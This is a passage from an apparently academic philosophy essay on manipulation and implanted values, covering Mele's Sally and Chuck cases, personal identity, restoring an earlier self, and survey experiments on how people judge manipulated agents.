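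The desire also continues to give Beth reasons for as long as she has it. She may have reason to get rid of her love of the work and, in the meantime, reason to stay and finish the manuscript. Her other aims may give her reason to keep the desire. Hubin mentions John Stuart Mill's observation that people who want happiness above all may do better to develop other desires. If Beth is happier with her long hours than she was before, her wish to be happy gives her a reason to keep her love of philosophy.

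It's also unclear whether giving up philosophy would get Beth what she wants. The dean has already changed her, and if she quits purely because he wanted her to love philosophy, his wishes still determine how she spends her evenings. If she objects to being useful to him, she could work just as hard at another university. If she objects to having a value she never had the chance to assess, she can assess it now and perhaps keep it. She would clearly have to give up philosophy only if she refused to hold any value that someone else had planned for her, and few people would maintain that refusal once they considered that their parents had planned some of their values too.

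### When the desire doesn't survive the news

Beth might instead hear about the dean and find the next morning that she no longer cares about the manuscript. Richard Brandt made this kind of response a test of rationality in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the test uses a procedure Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence her with prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, or artificially induced states such as relaxation. Brandt calls a desire irrational if it would not survive this procedure and rational otherwise, so "rational" here means only that it isn't irrational to have the desire.

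The test can take account of where a desire came from. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper lists four kinds of desire or aversion that Brandt considered mistaken. Some depend on false beliefs, and some come from advertising or cultural bias instead of experience. Others arise when people generalize from untypical examples, as when someone bitten by one dog comes to fear all dogs. The rest result from severe early deprivation, as when childhood poverty leads to a craving for wealth. Beth's new love of long hours is a bit like a desire produced by advertising, since she didn't acquire it by trying long hours and finding that they suited her.

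But Piper doubts that reflecting on these origins would make the desires go away. Someone who remembers a poor childhood may want wealth more than ever and feel proud of how far he has come. Brandt accepted that some desires are learned too firmly in early life to extinguish, and that these count as rational by his definition. Sennett objects that the craving of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, friends and job would then pass the test. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper describes a reading on which any desire that survives the procedure, for whatever reason, is rational. This reading has an especially bad result for implanted values. If the psychologists are careless, the file may destroy Sally's wish to kill George and so make it irrational, but the wish becomes rational if they implant it thoroughly enough to survive.

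A desire can also fail the test when there is nothing wrong with it. Hubin suggests that your desire to spend your life with someone might not survive knowing every thought that person has ever had, and your desire for a dinner of tripe might not survive a vivid awareness of where tripe comes from. The cause may be insecurity or squeamishness, and you still have a reason to act on the desire as long as you have it. Hubin thinks the relevant question is whether a desire should survive the facts. He contrasts these cases with that of a friend who wants to buy certain shares only to make money. She should stop wanting them when she learns that they are about to crash. But if Beth loves the work for its own sake, learning that this love was implanted can't show that it fails to serve some further desire, because it doesn't depend on one.

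If Beth's enthusiasm vanishes because she keeps picturing the brainwashers at work, she has lost the end and the reason it gave her to stay late. That doesn't show she was wrong to have that end. She might even regret losing it, as someone might regret no longer being able to enjoy tripe.

### Whether it is rational to act on the value

If Beth or Sally keeps the implanted value, a further question is whether it is rational for her to act on it. On the usual desire-based view, Sally acts rationally when she kills George if she expects to get away with it and killing him best serves what she wants. Ishtiyaque Haji has proposed that cases of radical reversal support a historical limit on judgments of practical rationality, as they do on judgments of responsibility. The same psychology might then make a killing rational for Chuck but not for Sally. The limit would apply both before and after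 disclosure, so the file would only help Sally discover that the limit applies to her.

Such a limit might make some desires what Hubin calls "rationally impotent", meaning that they don't help to make the actions that satisfy them rational. Hubin argues that no basic desire is impotent in this way as long as satisfying it is logically possible, so he would deny that Sally's wish to kill George is impotent because of how she got it.

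Haji's proposal is attractive because it could imply that Sally shouldn't act on her new values even if she doesn't disapprove of them. But if none of those values can make an action rational, and her old ones are gone, it's unclear what she could rationally do instead. Someone who accepts the limit could allow some implanted values to count, such as a love of opera, but would then need to explain why the wish to kill George doesn't. Alternatively, what is rational for Sally now could still depend partly on the values she had before the psychologists came.

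## Whether the earlier self has a claim to be restored

In Mele's original story, the psychologists give Sally her old values back while she sleeps, without asking her first. She would probably have refused. Few readers object to this second operation, although it uses the same methods as the first. In Sally told, the psychologists don't return, but suppose they kept a record of her old values and a hospital can restore them. If Sally accepts, there is little to argue about. But suppose she reads the file, thinks it over and says no. Her friends reply that the kind woman she was before her values were changed would have said yes.

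### Whether she is still Sally

Some philosophers doubt that the woman who wakes up is Sally. De Marco and Cyr list Nomy Arpaly, Manuel Vargas and Benjamin Matheson among those who raise this worry, and Mele, Haji and Cuypers among those who argue that a person can survive such manipulation.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives the best-known psychological test, which counts direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or still holding a belief. A person today is strongly connected to someone yesterday if there are at least half as many connections between them as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Overlapping chains of strong connectedness make up psychological continuity. On this test, a later person is the same as an earlier one if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with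 the earlier one. Nobody knows how to count these connections, but Sally keeps her memory and most of her beliefs, so she probably passes.

Mele similarly replies that this sort of brainwashing doesn't break psychological continuity, and that Sally also survives on theories that don't rely on psychology, such as those on which a person is a living human animal. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, finds the point about continuity plausible only because Sally keeps her memory. He thinks she would be a new person by Parfit's test if the psychologists had also given her false memories of a killer's life.

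But survival may not be what matters most. Parfit remarks that he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character". Matheson adds that someone can be the same human being but, as people often say, not the person she used to be. He calls two such stages of a life practically distinct. He thinks that if the psychologists restored Sally after she killed George, we would have no grounds for treating the restored woman as the killer.

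Whether the woman who wakes up is still Sally affects who owns the new values. If she is literally someone new, the psychologists destroyed Sally and put another person in her place. This person had no earlier values for them to override, so Mele's four conditions don't cover her, and she is more like Ernie than like a brainwashed adult. Her cruelty could then be as much her own as anyone's starting character is. If she is still Sally, the cruelty replaced values she had built up herself, and the historical objection to calling it hers remains.

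Matheson's theory of ownership doesn't depend on settling this. He holds that a mental state is a person's own if and only if it belongs to, or is partly grounded in, a coherent set of her psychological states. To explain coherence, he imagines an ideal narrator who knows everything in her mind and tries to tell an intelligible story about why she acted. The story must fit her memories and plans and include why she thinks she became this sort of person. The narrator can't tell such a story about Sally, because her memories of a lifetime of kindness don't explain a killer's values. Matheson thinks she would be horrified, not just surprised, and might suspect that someone else had put the values there.

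However, he allows that one false memory could fix the story if it explained the change, for instance as a religious conversion. He compares this to the case of the apostle Paul, whose experience on the road to Damascus made sense of his break with his past. The psychologists' file also explains the change, and its explanation is true. So Matheson's theory seems to imply that reading the file could help make the cruelty Sally's own. This is awkward, since the file is the best evidence that somebody forced the cruelty on her.

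### Undoing a wrong or repeating it

Sally's friends argue that the psychologists wronged her by changing her without her agreement, and that restoring her would undo what they did and return something she had worked for. David Zimmerman, whom Talbert quotes, says that a victim like Beth may feel cheated of the opportunity to create herself. Sally had already used that opportunity, and the psychologists removed the character she had created.

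A historical theorist can argue that Sally's restored kindness would be her own, even though an operation would implant it overnight, because the doctors would be copying values she had developed herself. Mele's conditions wouldn't rule out crediting her for what she did next, because they apply only when the new values are radically unlike the old ones.

The argument for leaving Beth as she is starts from what made the original manipulation wrong. According to Talbert, the dean's conduct is so offensive because he judged that any objections Beth would have raised weren't enough to outweigh what he hoped to gain. Doctors who restored her over her protests would be treating her objections the same way. She may also have started things she cares about that the old Beth would abandon. Talbert adds that her loss doesn't seem very great from her present point of view, because she likes who she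 is.

Beth's friends can say that these objections came from the brainwashers and so shouldn't count. But we usually let people refuse brain surgery if they understand the choice, without asking them to prove that their reasons have a respectable origin. In the *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, William Hirstein suggests that Phineas Gage, whose character famously changed after a brain injury, may have become a different person because he lost rational capacities vital to identity. If Beth had lost such capacities, other people might have to decide for her, but she can follow an argument as well as she ever could.

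This weakens the case for forcing restoration on Beth. If she is the same person, then she is the victim, and victims normally decide for themselves which remedies to accept. If she is someone new, the victim no longer exists, and restoring the old Beth would mean sacrificing a person who has done nothing wrong. Sally's case is harder only because George needs protection. We may lock her up, and perhaps do more if nothing else works, but the reason would be his safety, not a claim held by the earlier Sally.

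### The Russian who binds his later self

Perhaps the earlier self would have a stronger claim if she had left instructions. In an example that first appeared in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), a young Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

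Usually the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat. The troops should retreat. This can fail when something clouds the person's judgment, as when someone who has asked you never to give him cigarettes starts pleading for one. But the Russian's judgment is clear. Parfit thinks the Russian's wife can still plausibly believe that she isn't released, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and he is no longer there to release her.

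Suppose that Sally had heard rumors about the psychologists and made her sister promise to have her restored, whatever she might say afterwards. The sister would then have Sally's explicit request, which is much better than a guess about what she would have wanted. She could also argue, as the wife does, that the woman who now refuses isn't the one she made the promise to.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, shows why this reasoning is risky. Parfit accepts that a promise can bind only the self who makes it. But if the middle-aged Russian is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. Likewise, if the new Sally is a different self, the old Sally had no right to sign her up for brain surgery. And if she is the same self, she can change her mind. One could object that the new Sally, unlike the Russian's later self, exists only because somebody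 got rid of the old one. But the new Sally didn't do that, even though it is a good reason to grieve for the old one.

Beck also points out that the wife made her promise to the whole man, not only to the socialist in him. He still has many of his old memories and traits, so he should keep some of his power to release her. Sally keeps her memories too, and the sister loved her for more than her kindness.

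The sister might do better to say that the implanted values cloud Sally's judgment, as a craving does. But Sally isn't fighting a craving, and her refusal of the operation agrees with her judgment.

### Choosing when the choice changes the chooser

People often have to make decisions that will change what they value, even when nobody is manipulating them. The main example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) is someone deciding whether to adopt a child. She has close friends and helps run an evening club for disabled adults, and she currently prefers that life to being a parent. But she knows that if she adopts, she will come to prefer being a parent. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change a person's core values "transformative". According to ordinary decision theory, she should choose what she most prefers, but the theory doesn't specify whether to use her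 present preferences or her future ones.

Pettigrew argues that asking an agent which preferences she would prefer to have may not help, because her answer is likely to change along with her preferences. Beth's answer has changed too. Before the brainwashing she preferred to have many interests, and now she prefers to be devoted to one.

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group of successive selves. Each self rates the options, and the one who has to decide uses a weighted average of all the ratings. Suppose that the old Beth would rate restoration at 9 out of 10 and staying as she is at 3, while the present Beth rates them at 4 and 8. Her future selves will probably be content either way, because they will have whichever values she ends up with. Say they would rate restoration at 9 if she has it, and staying as she is at 8 if she doesn't. If past, present and future count equally,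 restoration wins:

(9 + 4 + 9) / 3 ≈ 7.3, against (3 + 8 + 8) / 3 ≈ 6.3.

But if the present Beth gets 60% of the weight, her past selves 10% and her future selves 30%, restoration scores 6.0 and staying as she is scores 7.5.

These ratings are invented, but they show that the result depends on how much her past should count, which is what Beth and her friends disagree about. Pettigrew criticizes a rival theory, on which people must always stick to their earlier plans, for giving the "dead hand of the past" too much control. Yet Beth's past preferences seem to deserve some weight. Averaging also has a special problem when someone has implanted the present preferences. If the brainwashers had made Beth a fanatic who rated restoration at 0 and staying as she is at 10, they would have made the average less likely to favor restoration. Pettigrew's adoptive parent doesn't face this problem, since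 nobody designs her future self to influence the decision.

Paul's work also shows why we can't settle the matter by asking Beth afterwards. Pettigrew describes a worry that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which are ways of steering people's choices without forbidding anything. If a nudge changes someone's values, her later approval may not show that the nudge was acceptable, since she may approve only because her values changed. Likewise, Beth would thank the doctors whether they operated or left her alone.

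### Converts and new parents

Arpaly, like McKenna, compares manipulated agents with religious converts and new parents. McKenna thinks these cases are as close as a compatibilist can get to positive support from our intuitions. They bear even more clearly on restoration. A man who never expected to care about children may find that he'd give up anything for his newborn daughter. He never agreed to lose his former values, and his old friends may miss the man he was, but nobody thinks they could therefore have those values restored against his will.

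De Marco and Cyr cite replies to the comparison from Mele and from Haji and Cuypers, whose theories suggest how the cases differ. A convert has usually thought about what happened to her, and a new father may already have cared about people who needed him. Their existing values may therefore have produced or approved the change, as Haji and Cuypers require. The psychologists, by contrast, bypassed Sally's judgment, which Mele also objects to.

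This is a good answer when the convert or parent used her own judgment, but some real changes may be less thoughtful. Arpaly asks why the influence of an evil person should excuse someone if similar bad luck wouldn't. Mele would deny this contrast, because he treats Natalie, whose values changed in a storm, much as he treats Sally. He would then have to say that a parent whose values changed as drastically as Natalie's, with as little help from her judgment, may not own them at first either. Even so, it would be strange if her friends could therefore have her changed back. So it seems a person can have the right to keep a value that isn't yet fully her own.

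### One day, twenty years, and a cruel man made kind

The earlier self's case is strongest on the first morning. Beth's friendships, plans and promises all come from her old life, while her new life has produced only one evening with a manuscript. Her refusal is also only a few hours old and may not last. It seems reasonable for her husband, if she has one, to ask her to wait before she resigns from anything or gives up her friends. He could also ask her to accept a smaller operation that returns the values the brainwashers removed but leaves her new devotion to philosophy intact. Beth would then have both sets of values and could decide how to live. The operation should still require her consent, but it would answer much of the old Beth's complaint.

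After twenty years, the case for restoration is much weaker. Beth has written books, taught students and perhaps married someone the old Beth never met. Full restoration would take away her reasons for caring about much of this. It also wouldn't produce the woman she would have become without the manipulation, because the old Beth's values would have changed over two decades. Beck makes a similar point about the Russian's wife, who must have changed a good deal by middle age. The friends who want the old Beth back have changed somewhat as well.

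*Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Matheson 2023) has an example that suggests how restoration would look to Beth after twenty years with her implanted values. At 25, Tracy is vindictive and wants to kill George, a rival for a job. She builds a machine that will give her an irresistible desire to kill him in fifty years' time, and erases her memory of it. She gradually becomes kind, marries George and has a family with him. When she is 75, the machine activates and she kills him. Matheson thinks that the old woman is the same person as the young one but practically distinct from her, and that she isn't fully responsible, although she may owe something to those she has harmed. To the old Tracy, it is as if a stranger had manipulated her. If doctors forced Beth's earlier values on her after those twenty years, she could have the same complaint, even if the earlier Beth was a much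 better person than the young Tracy.

Finally, suppose that the psychologists make Chuck kind permanently, rather than for a single day as in Mele's story. The old Chuck never consented. He had worked for years to become merciless, and he would certainly want his old character back, so every argument for restoring Sally against her will applies to him as well. But the new Chuck is appalled by the idea of being changed back. We obviously shouldn't restore a murderer who would go on killing, but even if Chuck were in prison for life and could never hurt anyone again, it still seems wrong to make him cruel against his will.

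Anyone who agrees about Chuck but would force restoration on Sally, even if she were locked up and harmless, must be relying partly on the view that kindness is better than cruelty, and not only on what the earlier self wanted. That difference in value may well matter, but if it is enough to justify operating on Sally without her consent, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also justify operating on the original Chuck, whom nobody had manipulated, to make him kind.

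## Experiments on how people judge manipulated agents

Nearly every argument so far relies partly on how people react to a story. Mele expects readers to excuse Sally, and Pereboom expects people who haven't taken a side to excuse Plum. Researchers have tested such predictions by giving similar stories to members of the public. The experiments examine whether people excuse a manipulated agent and, if so, which part of the story makes them do it.

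### Bill and Dr. Z

Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, recruited 240 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They all read about Bill, who sees a woman he hates, Mrs. White, jogging in the park. He thinks calmly about his desires and values, decides to kill her, and afterwards wholeheartedly endorses the killing. They also read about Dr. Z, an expert at indoctrination who wants White dead. He plans to take an infant from an orphanage and raise him to kill her, and similar plans have already worked with five other children.

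In the version given to half the readers, Dr. Z raised Bill, who never found out about the plan. In the other version, another family adopted Bill at the last minute, and he came to hate White by chance. Of the readers given the chance version, 91% agreed that Bill killed White of his own free will, compared with 36% of those given the version in which Dr. Z raised him.

Sripada suspected that people excused Bill because they thought the upbringing had damaged his mind, not because he lacked ultimate control over who he became. So the survey also asked about two kinds of damage. The first was corrupted information, such as Bill knowing only lies about White or never having learned why killing is wrong. The second was conflict with his "deep self", meaning that the killing didn't reflect the kind of person he truly was.

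Mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect of Dr. Z's scheme on judgments of free will passes through people's opinions about Bill's mind. This indirect effect made up 82% of the total, and the remaining direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Sripada infers that people excuse manipulated agents for reasons a compatibilist can accept, and adds that compatibilists don't need historical conditions like Mele's to explain these reactions.

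But mediation analysis can't show which judgment came first. Sripada randomly assigned participants to stories, but couldn't randomly assign their opinions about Bill's deep self. Some may have decided that Bill wasn't free and only then concluded that he couldn't really have wanted to kill anyone. The analysis also can't show that participants understood the questions as Sripada intended.

In a second study, Sripada tried to change people's opinions about Bill's mind directly. Another 120 people read that Dr. Z had raised Bill, along with a new paragraph saying that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about White, and wasn't in the grip of an irresistible impulse. This time 66% agreed that he killed her of his own free will. The new paragraph cut average agreement with the statements about corrupted information from 63% to 30%, but agreement with those about his deep self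 fell only from 38% to 32%. This suggests that people had mainly been imagining Bill as ignorant. Ignorance may not explain the remaining gap between 66% and 91%.

### Which judgment comes first

In *Outsourcing the deep self* (2016), Björnsson points out that two of Sripada's three statements about the deep self mention Dr. Z. One includes the claim that "Bill killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Someone could agree with that because she thinks Dr. Z determined what Bill did, which is what incompatibilists object to.

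Björnsson repeated the first study without mentioning Dr. Z in those statements. He recruited 361 people and kept the 301 who correctly answered two questions about the story. He also replaced a question about whether Bill was in control with one about whether he deserved punishment, and added a statement that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explained the killing. When he ran Sripada's analysis on the new answers, the direct part was no longer negligible, at 43% of the total effect.

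Björnsson then compared how well different causal orders fitted the answers, with a penalty for complexity. The order Sripada needs, in which people judge the deep self first and freedom afterwards, did much worse than the best alternatives. The answers fitted better with the idea that people doubted whether the killing reflected the real Bill partly because they already thought its explanation lay outside his control. He concludes that the ordinary idea of a deep self depends both on what is inside a person and on where it came from.

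This evidence is better than Sripada's, but it isn't decisive. When Björnsson reanalyzed Sripada's published figures, the order Sripada assumed did better, although a direct effect showed up there too. Björnsson distrusts that comparison because of the faulty wording. Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that statements about who someone is "deep down" are metaphorical, so people's answers measure their opinions only roughly. In Cova's simulations, measurement error left an apparent direct effect even when opinions about the deep self entirely determined judgments of responsibility. That makes the 43% less impressive, though it doesn't settle which judgment comes first.

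A direct effect doesn't necessarily favor incompatibilism either. Neither researcher varied whether determinism was true. When people agreed that factors outside Bill's control explained the killing, they were probably thinking of Dr. Z, not of the past and the laws of nature. Björnsson accepts that they might have been responding to some historical condition, such as bypassing, or to the mere fact that another person had intervened. A historical compatibilist can therefore count much of the 43% as support for their view. Björnsson doesn't think such reactions refute compatibilism. In his talk *Having your strings pulled*, he proposed an error theory for manipulation arguments, an explanation of how they can seem convincing and still be wrong.

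### One feature at a time

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, studied the elements of manipulation separately. They ran seven experiments with 480 people in each, using six stories in which a chain of events ends in a death. In one, Cedric is having breakfast in Manhattan when a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he jumps up to knock the table into Cedric, who falls and dies. In the version without a manipulator, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than let the coffee scald him.

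Each later experiment added one feature to the person or thing that started the chain. The table gives the average rating of the second person, the businessman in this story, on a 1-to-7 scale that combines moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation.

| Feature of whoever starts the chain | Second person's rating with the feature | Rating without it |
|---|---|---|
| All the features below, compared with an animal, object or robot | 3.52 | 5.74 |
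| Being human | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| Acting intentionally | 3.63 | 3.96 |
| Foreseeing what the second person will do | 4.20 | 3.92 |
| Intending what the second person does | 5.47 | 5.83 |
| Intending the death as well | 4.87 | 5.44 |
| Producing the death by bypassing the second person's reasoning | 3.63 | 5.42 |

The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the second person's state of mind also differs between experiments. He means to kill in the first row and the last three. Being human, acting intentionally and foreseeing the result made no reliable difference to how people judged him. The two kinds of intention lowered his rating a little, and bypassing lowered it by almost two points. Among the stories in which he means to kill, his average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only with bypassing.

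Murray and Lombrozo also tested the reverse effect and found that people sometimes held the tourist less responsible when the businessman also meant to kill. The businessman can't have influenced a pill that was already falling, so part of the apparent effect of manipulation may just come from two people having the same aim. Bypassing, however, lowered the victim's responsibility rating by much more than anything about the victim lowered the manipulator's.

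They conclude that manipulation arguments face a dilemma. If the story includes bypassing, people deny that a victim who means to kill is responsible, but he then differs in a relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, because determinism as such doesn't involve bypassing. If the story doesn't include bypassing, people don't excuse him. They also report that Adam Feltz, who tested Pereboom's four cases in 2013, found an average rating below the midpoint only when someone intentionally implanted the desire directly.

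These results clearly help compatibilists who excuse some victims of manipulation, but it's less clear that they help the historical view in particular. Participants may assume that the businessman can't resist the desperate desire to kill that the drug gives him. Talbert would excuse someone who acted on an irresistible urge, whatever its source, so a structural theorist could accept the businessman's low rating without appealing to how he acquired the desire. To separate the two views, the story would have to give him a new value that he holds calmly and could resist acting on.

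### Whether the manipulator's plan matters

Philosophers who focus on the manipulator think that a victim is less to blame when someone else meant him to do what he did. Phillips and Shaw tested this in *Manipulating morality* (2015), using a story in which nobody's brain is tampered with. A government destroys farm machinery and food stores, and hungry industrial workers raid a village and kill innocent people. Some of the 78 participants read that the government had planned it all to start a war, and the others read that it had caused the shortage by accident. Participants blamed the workers less when there was a plan (4.35 on average, against 5.32), even though the workers knew nothing about it.

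In a second study, with 334 people, the government always planned to attack a particular village, but in one version the workers raided a different one. People blamed the workers slightly more in that version (4.27, against 3.89) and blamed the government about equally in both. From further studies, Phillips and Shaw conclude that the government seems to control the workers when they do what it intended. They reject the alternative explanations that people divide up a fixed amount of blame or think the workers faced a harder situation.

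De Marco and Cyr thought that Sally would be no more responsible if the psychologists botched the operation and she killed the wrong neighbor. Phillips and Shaw's participants did respond to this kind of mismatch between what the manipulator intended and what the agent did. The difference was small, but it gives manipulator-focused accounts some support. The manipulators' intentions had similarly modest effects in Murray and Lombrozo's experiments.

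The evidence is mixed on cases like Natalie's, where a storm has the same effect as the psychologists' manipulation. Murray and Lombrozo report that in Feltz's study, a brain tumor reduced people's judgments of responsibility significantly less than an intentional manipulator did. But Latham and Tierney (2023), in *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect*, report unpublished work in which Björnsson found that an infection reduced them as much as an intentional manipulator did.

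### Goddesses, murders and lost wallets

Cova studied how people judge agents like Ernie, whom a goddess designs before he exists. The first zygote study had 532 participants after exclusions. In its story, a goddess creates a zygote that will grow into a man named Bill. She is certain in one version that he will kill his aunt on his thirtieth birthday to inherit from her early, and in another that he will give his inheritance to create a homeless shelter. Across the two versions, 88% of participants held Bill responsible.

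For the murder, the average score on a scale from −3 to 3 was 1.90 when the goddess created him so that he was certain to commit it, and 2.73 when she had nothing to do with his birth. When she created him but gave the murder only a 95% chance, the score was 2.23, which was not reliably different from 1.90. So people held the designed murderer a little less responsible, but apparently not because determinism guaranteed what he would do.

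In a second study, 1,111 people read about Bill, who either keeps or returns a wallet containing $500. Cova varied separately whether the goddess created him and whether she could predict his choice with certainty. Again most people (78%) held him responsible when both were true, and neither factor had a reliable effect on their overall judgments. To test whether the mere presence of a goddess who could have stopped Bill had lowered all the ratings, Cova gave 255 more people a story without one. They held Bill slightly more responsible for keeping the wallet (1.25, compared with 0.85 when a goddess designed him), but no more responsible for returning it.

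The zygote argument therefore can't rely on a widely shared reaction that Ernie isn't responsible. Together, Cova's results and Murray and Lombrozo's make it look natural to excuse someone whose judgment a manipulator has bypassed but still hold a designed person responsible. That seems close to what most participants think, although critics of compatibilism often treat the combination as unstable.

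In a pilot study with 391 people, Cova reused the Dr. Z case and added a version in which Dr. Z raises Bill to save White instead of killing her. Dr. Z's scheme lowered ratings of Bill's responsibility for killing her from 2.61 to 1.29, but for saving her only from 1.44 to 1.31. This fits Wolf and Nelkin's view that praise requires less than blame. It fits less well with Mele's view that Chuck deserves no credit for One Good Day, although Bill doesn't have Chuck's earlier history of cruelty.

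Cova explains the pattern by people's tendency to think everyone's true self is good. If so, they should find it easier to believe that the manipulated rescuer acted from his deep self than that the manipulated killer did. But the scheme lowered ratings of whether the agent acted from his deep self in both versions, by amounts that didn't differ significantly. People also thought the rescuer acted much less freely when Dr. Z had raised him, but still gave him nearly full credit. So the asymmetry between good and bad deeds seems real, at least for Bill, but its explanation is still unsettled.

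### Being the only one

Latham and Tierney noticed that Plum is the only manipulated person in his world, whereas determinism applies to everyone. They asked people about Katie, whose upbringing causally determines her to kill a man named Plum. In one version, she is the only person whose upbringing determines what they do, and in another, everyone's does. Two other versions replace upbringing with the past and the laws of nature.

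Latham and Tierney recruited 400 people and analyzed the answers of 273. Ratings of freedom and responsibility averaged 4.83 out of 7 when Katie was the exception, and 5.67 when everyone was in the same position. It made no detectable difference whether the cause was her upbringing or the past and the laws of nature. They infer that Plum seems less responsible partly because he alone is affected, which isn't true of an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

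This identifies a difference between Plum and the rest of us, but it's hard to see why the difference should affect what someone deserves. If Katie has an excuse because she was causally determined to kill, she shouldn't lose it because everyone else has the same excuse. Pereboom could say that people abandon a sound judgment when they realize it would excuse everyone. A compatibilist could answer that people compare Katie with whoever is normal in her world, and that someone who is no worse placed than anyone else has no grounds for complaint. The experiment's results are compatible with both replies.

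### What the answers can show

Mele doubts that we can learn much about complicated theoretical questions from the reactions of people without philosophical training. He would rather consult "reflective agnostics", people who have thought carefully about freedom and responsibility but are undecided about compatibilism. Cova answers that our notion of responsibility comes from everyday practice, so an argument detached from that practice may give most people no reason to worry.

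Philosophical training doesn't guarantee reliable reactions. Sripada cites psychological research showing that people are poor at identifying which feature of a situation causes their response to it, and there is no obvious reason to think philosophers are an exception. Björnsson adds that compatibilists and incompatibilists may each attend to the details that suit their theories.

Surveys are most useful for finding out what people had in mind when they judged a case. If readers excuse Bill because they imagine that nobody taught him right from wrong, their reaction isn't evidence about a Bill who knows the difference. But even when people imagine the story as intended, their reaction shows only what they think, and a majority can be wrong about who deserves blame. The results also call for some caution because the studies excluded many participants. Murray and Lombrozo excluded between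 121 and 202 people from each experiment, mostly for failing a comprehension question or sharing an internet address with another participant. Latham and Tierney excluded almost a third of theirs. People who resist a story's premises may be more likely to be excluded, and they may also judge manipulation differently.

None of these experiments includes anyone much like Sally. Dr. Z takes Bill as an infant, and the goddess designs her man before he exists, so neither victim has adult values to lose. The businessman's desire is sudden, but readers learn nothing about any character he had built over the years. Mele's four conditions require both long-standing values and responsibility for having them, so the results leave his judgment about Sally almost untested. Bill's case is also not enough to support Sripada's claim that compatibilists can do without historical conditions.

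### Ownership, and a Bill who finds out

Most of the questions in these surveys are about freedom, responsibility and blame. The statements about the deep self are the most relevant to whether people think a value is the person's own. In Björnsson's study, agreement that the killing conflicted with Bill's deep self averaged 3.3 out of 7 when Dr. Z had raised him and 1.9 when he hadn't. So people tended to deny that the killing was foreign to Bill, but they were less sure when Dr. Z was involved. A structural theorist can cite the low average in the Dr. Z case, and a historical theorist can cite the increase.

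Cova asked more directly whether Bill's "very own desires and values" led him to kill, along with similar questions. In the pilot study, when Dr. Z had raised Bill, only 47% of people judged, on balance, that the killing came from Bill's deep self, yet 82% held him responsible for it. This suggests that people, like some philosophers, can blame someone for an action without being convinced that it was fully his own. Still, whether an action comes from who someone is "deep down" isn't quite the same question as whether he governs himself when he does it.

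None of these researchers varied what the victim knows about the manipulation. Bill never learns of Dr. Z's plan, the workers don't know what their government intended, and nobody in Cova's stories knows that the goddess exists. Latham and Tierney don't say whether Katie understands what determines her behavior.

Researchers could easily add a version in which Bill reads Dr. Z's notes a week before he meets White, thinks them over, and still wants to kill her. On Frankfurt's view, Bill's endorsement makes the desire his own whether or not he has read the notes. Fischer and Ravizza's remarks about accepting the results of surgery suggest that he might own it more fully if he knows where it came from. If people rated the informed Bill as acting more from his own values, researchers would also need a version in which he learns of the plan only after the killing. That would help to show whether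 the ratings depend on his having had a chance to reject the desire or simply on his approving of it once he knows its origin.

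## What happens to induced attitudes when people are told

Many psychology experiments depend on deceiving the participants, and the American Psychological Association expects researchers to explain the deception as soon as they can. This explanation, called debriefing, is similar to what Bill would learn from Dr. Z's notes. By measuring participants' attitudes again afterward, researchers can study the effects of disclosure on a small scale. No one has implanted a whole system of values, and most of these experiments concern beliefs, memories or opinions, so the results apply to Beth and Sally only by analogy.

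### Worthless scores and false memories

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked female students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly to test their sensitivity to other people. The researchers told each student that she had done well or badly, regardless of her answers, and later explained that they had chosen her result at random in advance. Although the students now had no evidence about their ability, those first told they had done well still thought better of their performance than those told they had done badly.

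The first experiment involved 60 high school students and the second 144 undergraduates, some of whom only watched others do the task and overheard the debriefing. These observers' impressions of the students they watched also persisted. Observers have no special attachment to someone else's score, so an impression can evidently outlast the evidence for it without being part of anyone's identity.

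Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) studied why induced beliefs persist after people learn that the evidence was fake. They gave people invented case histories suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters, and later admitted having made them up. People tended to keep the belief, apparently in part because they had thought of explanations for it. If you have worked out why a risk-taker would make a good firefighter, your explanation still seems sensible after you learn that the case histories were invented.

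Something similar could happen to Beth. By the time she hears about the dean, she may have found many reasons to spend her evening on the manuscript that have nothing to do with him. Those reasons, good or bad, might then sustain her devotion after she hears the news.

Ross and colleagues could generally remove the students' false impressions of themselves with a "process" debriefing, which also explained how such impressions persist. According to Rachel Greenspan and Elizabeth Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, later researchers have done better than standard debriefings by showing participants how the fake feedback worked. Greenspan and Loftus tested a fuller debriefing of their own on 439 students who had watched a video of a theft. For some of the students, they slipped two false details into the questions of a memory test, describing a woman's gray jacket as red and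 the stolen wallet as a camera.

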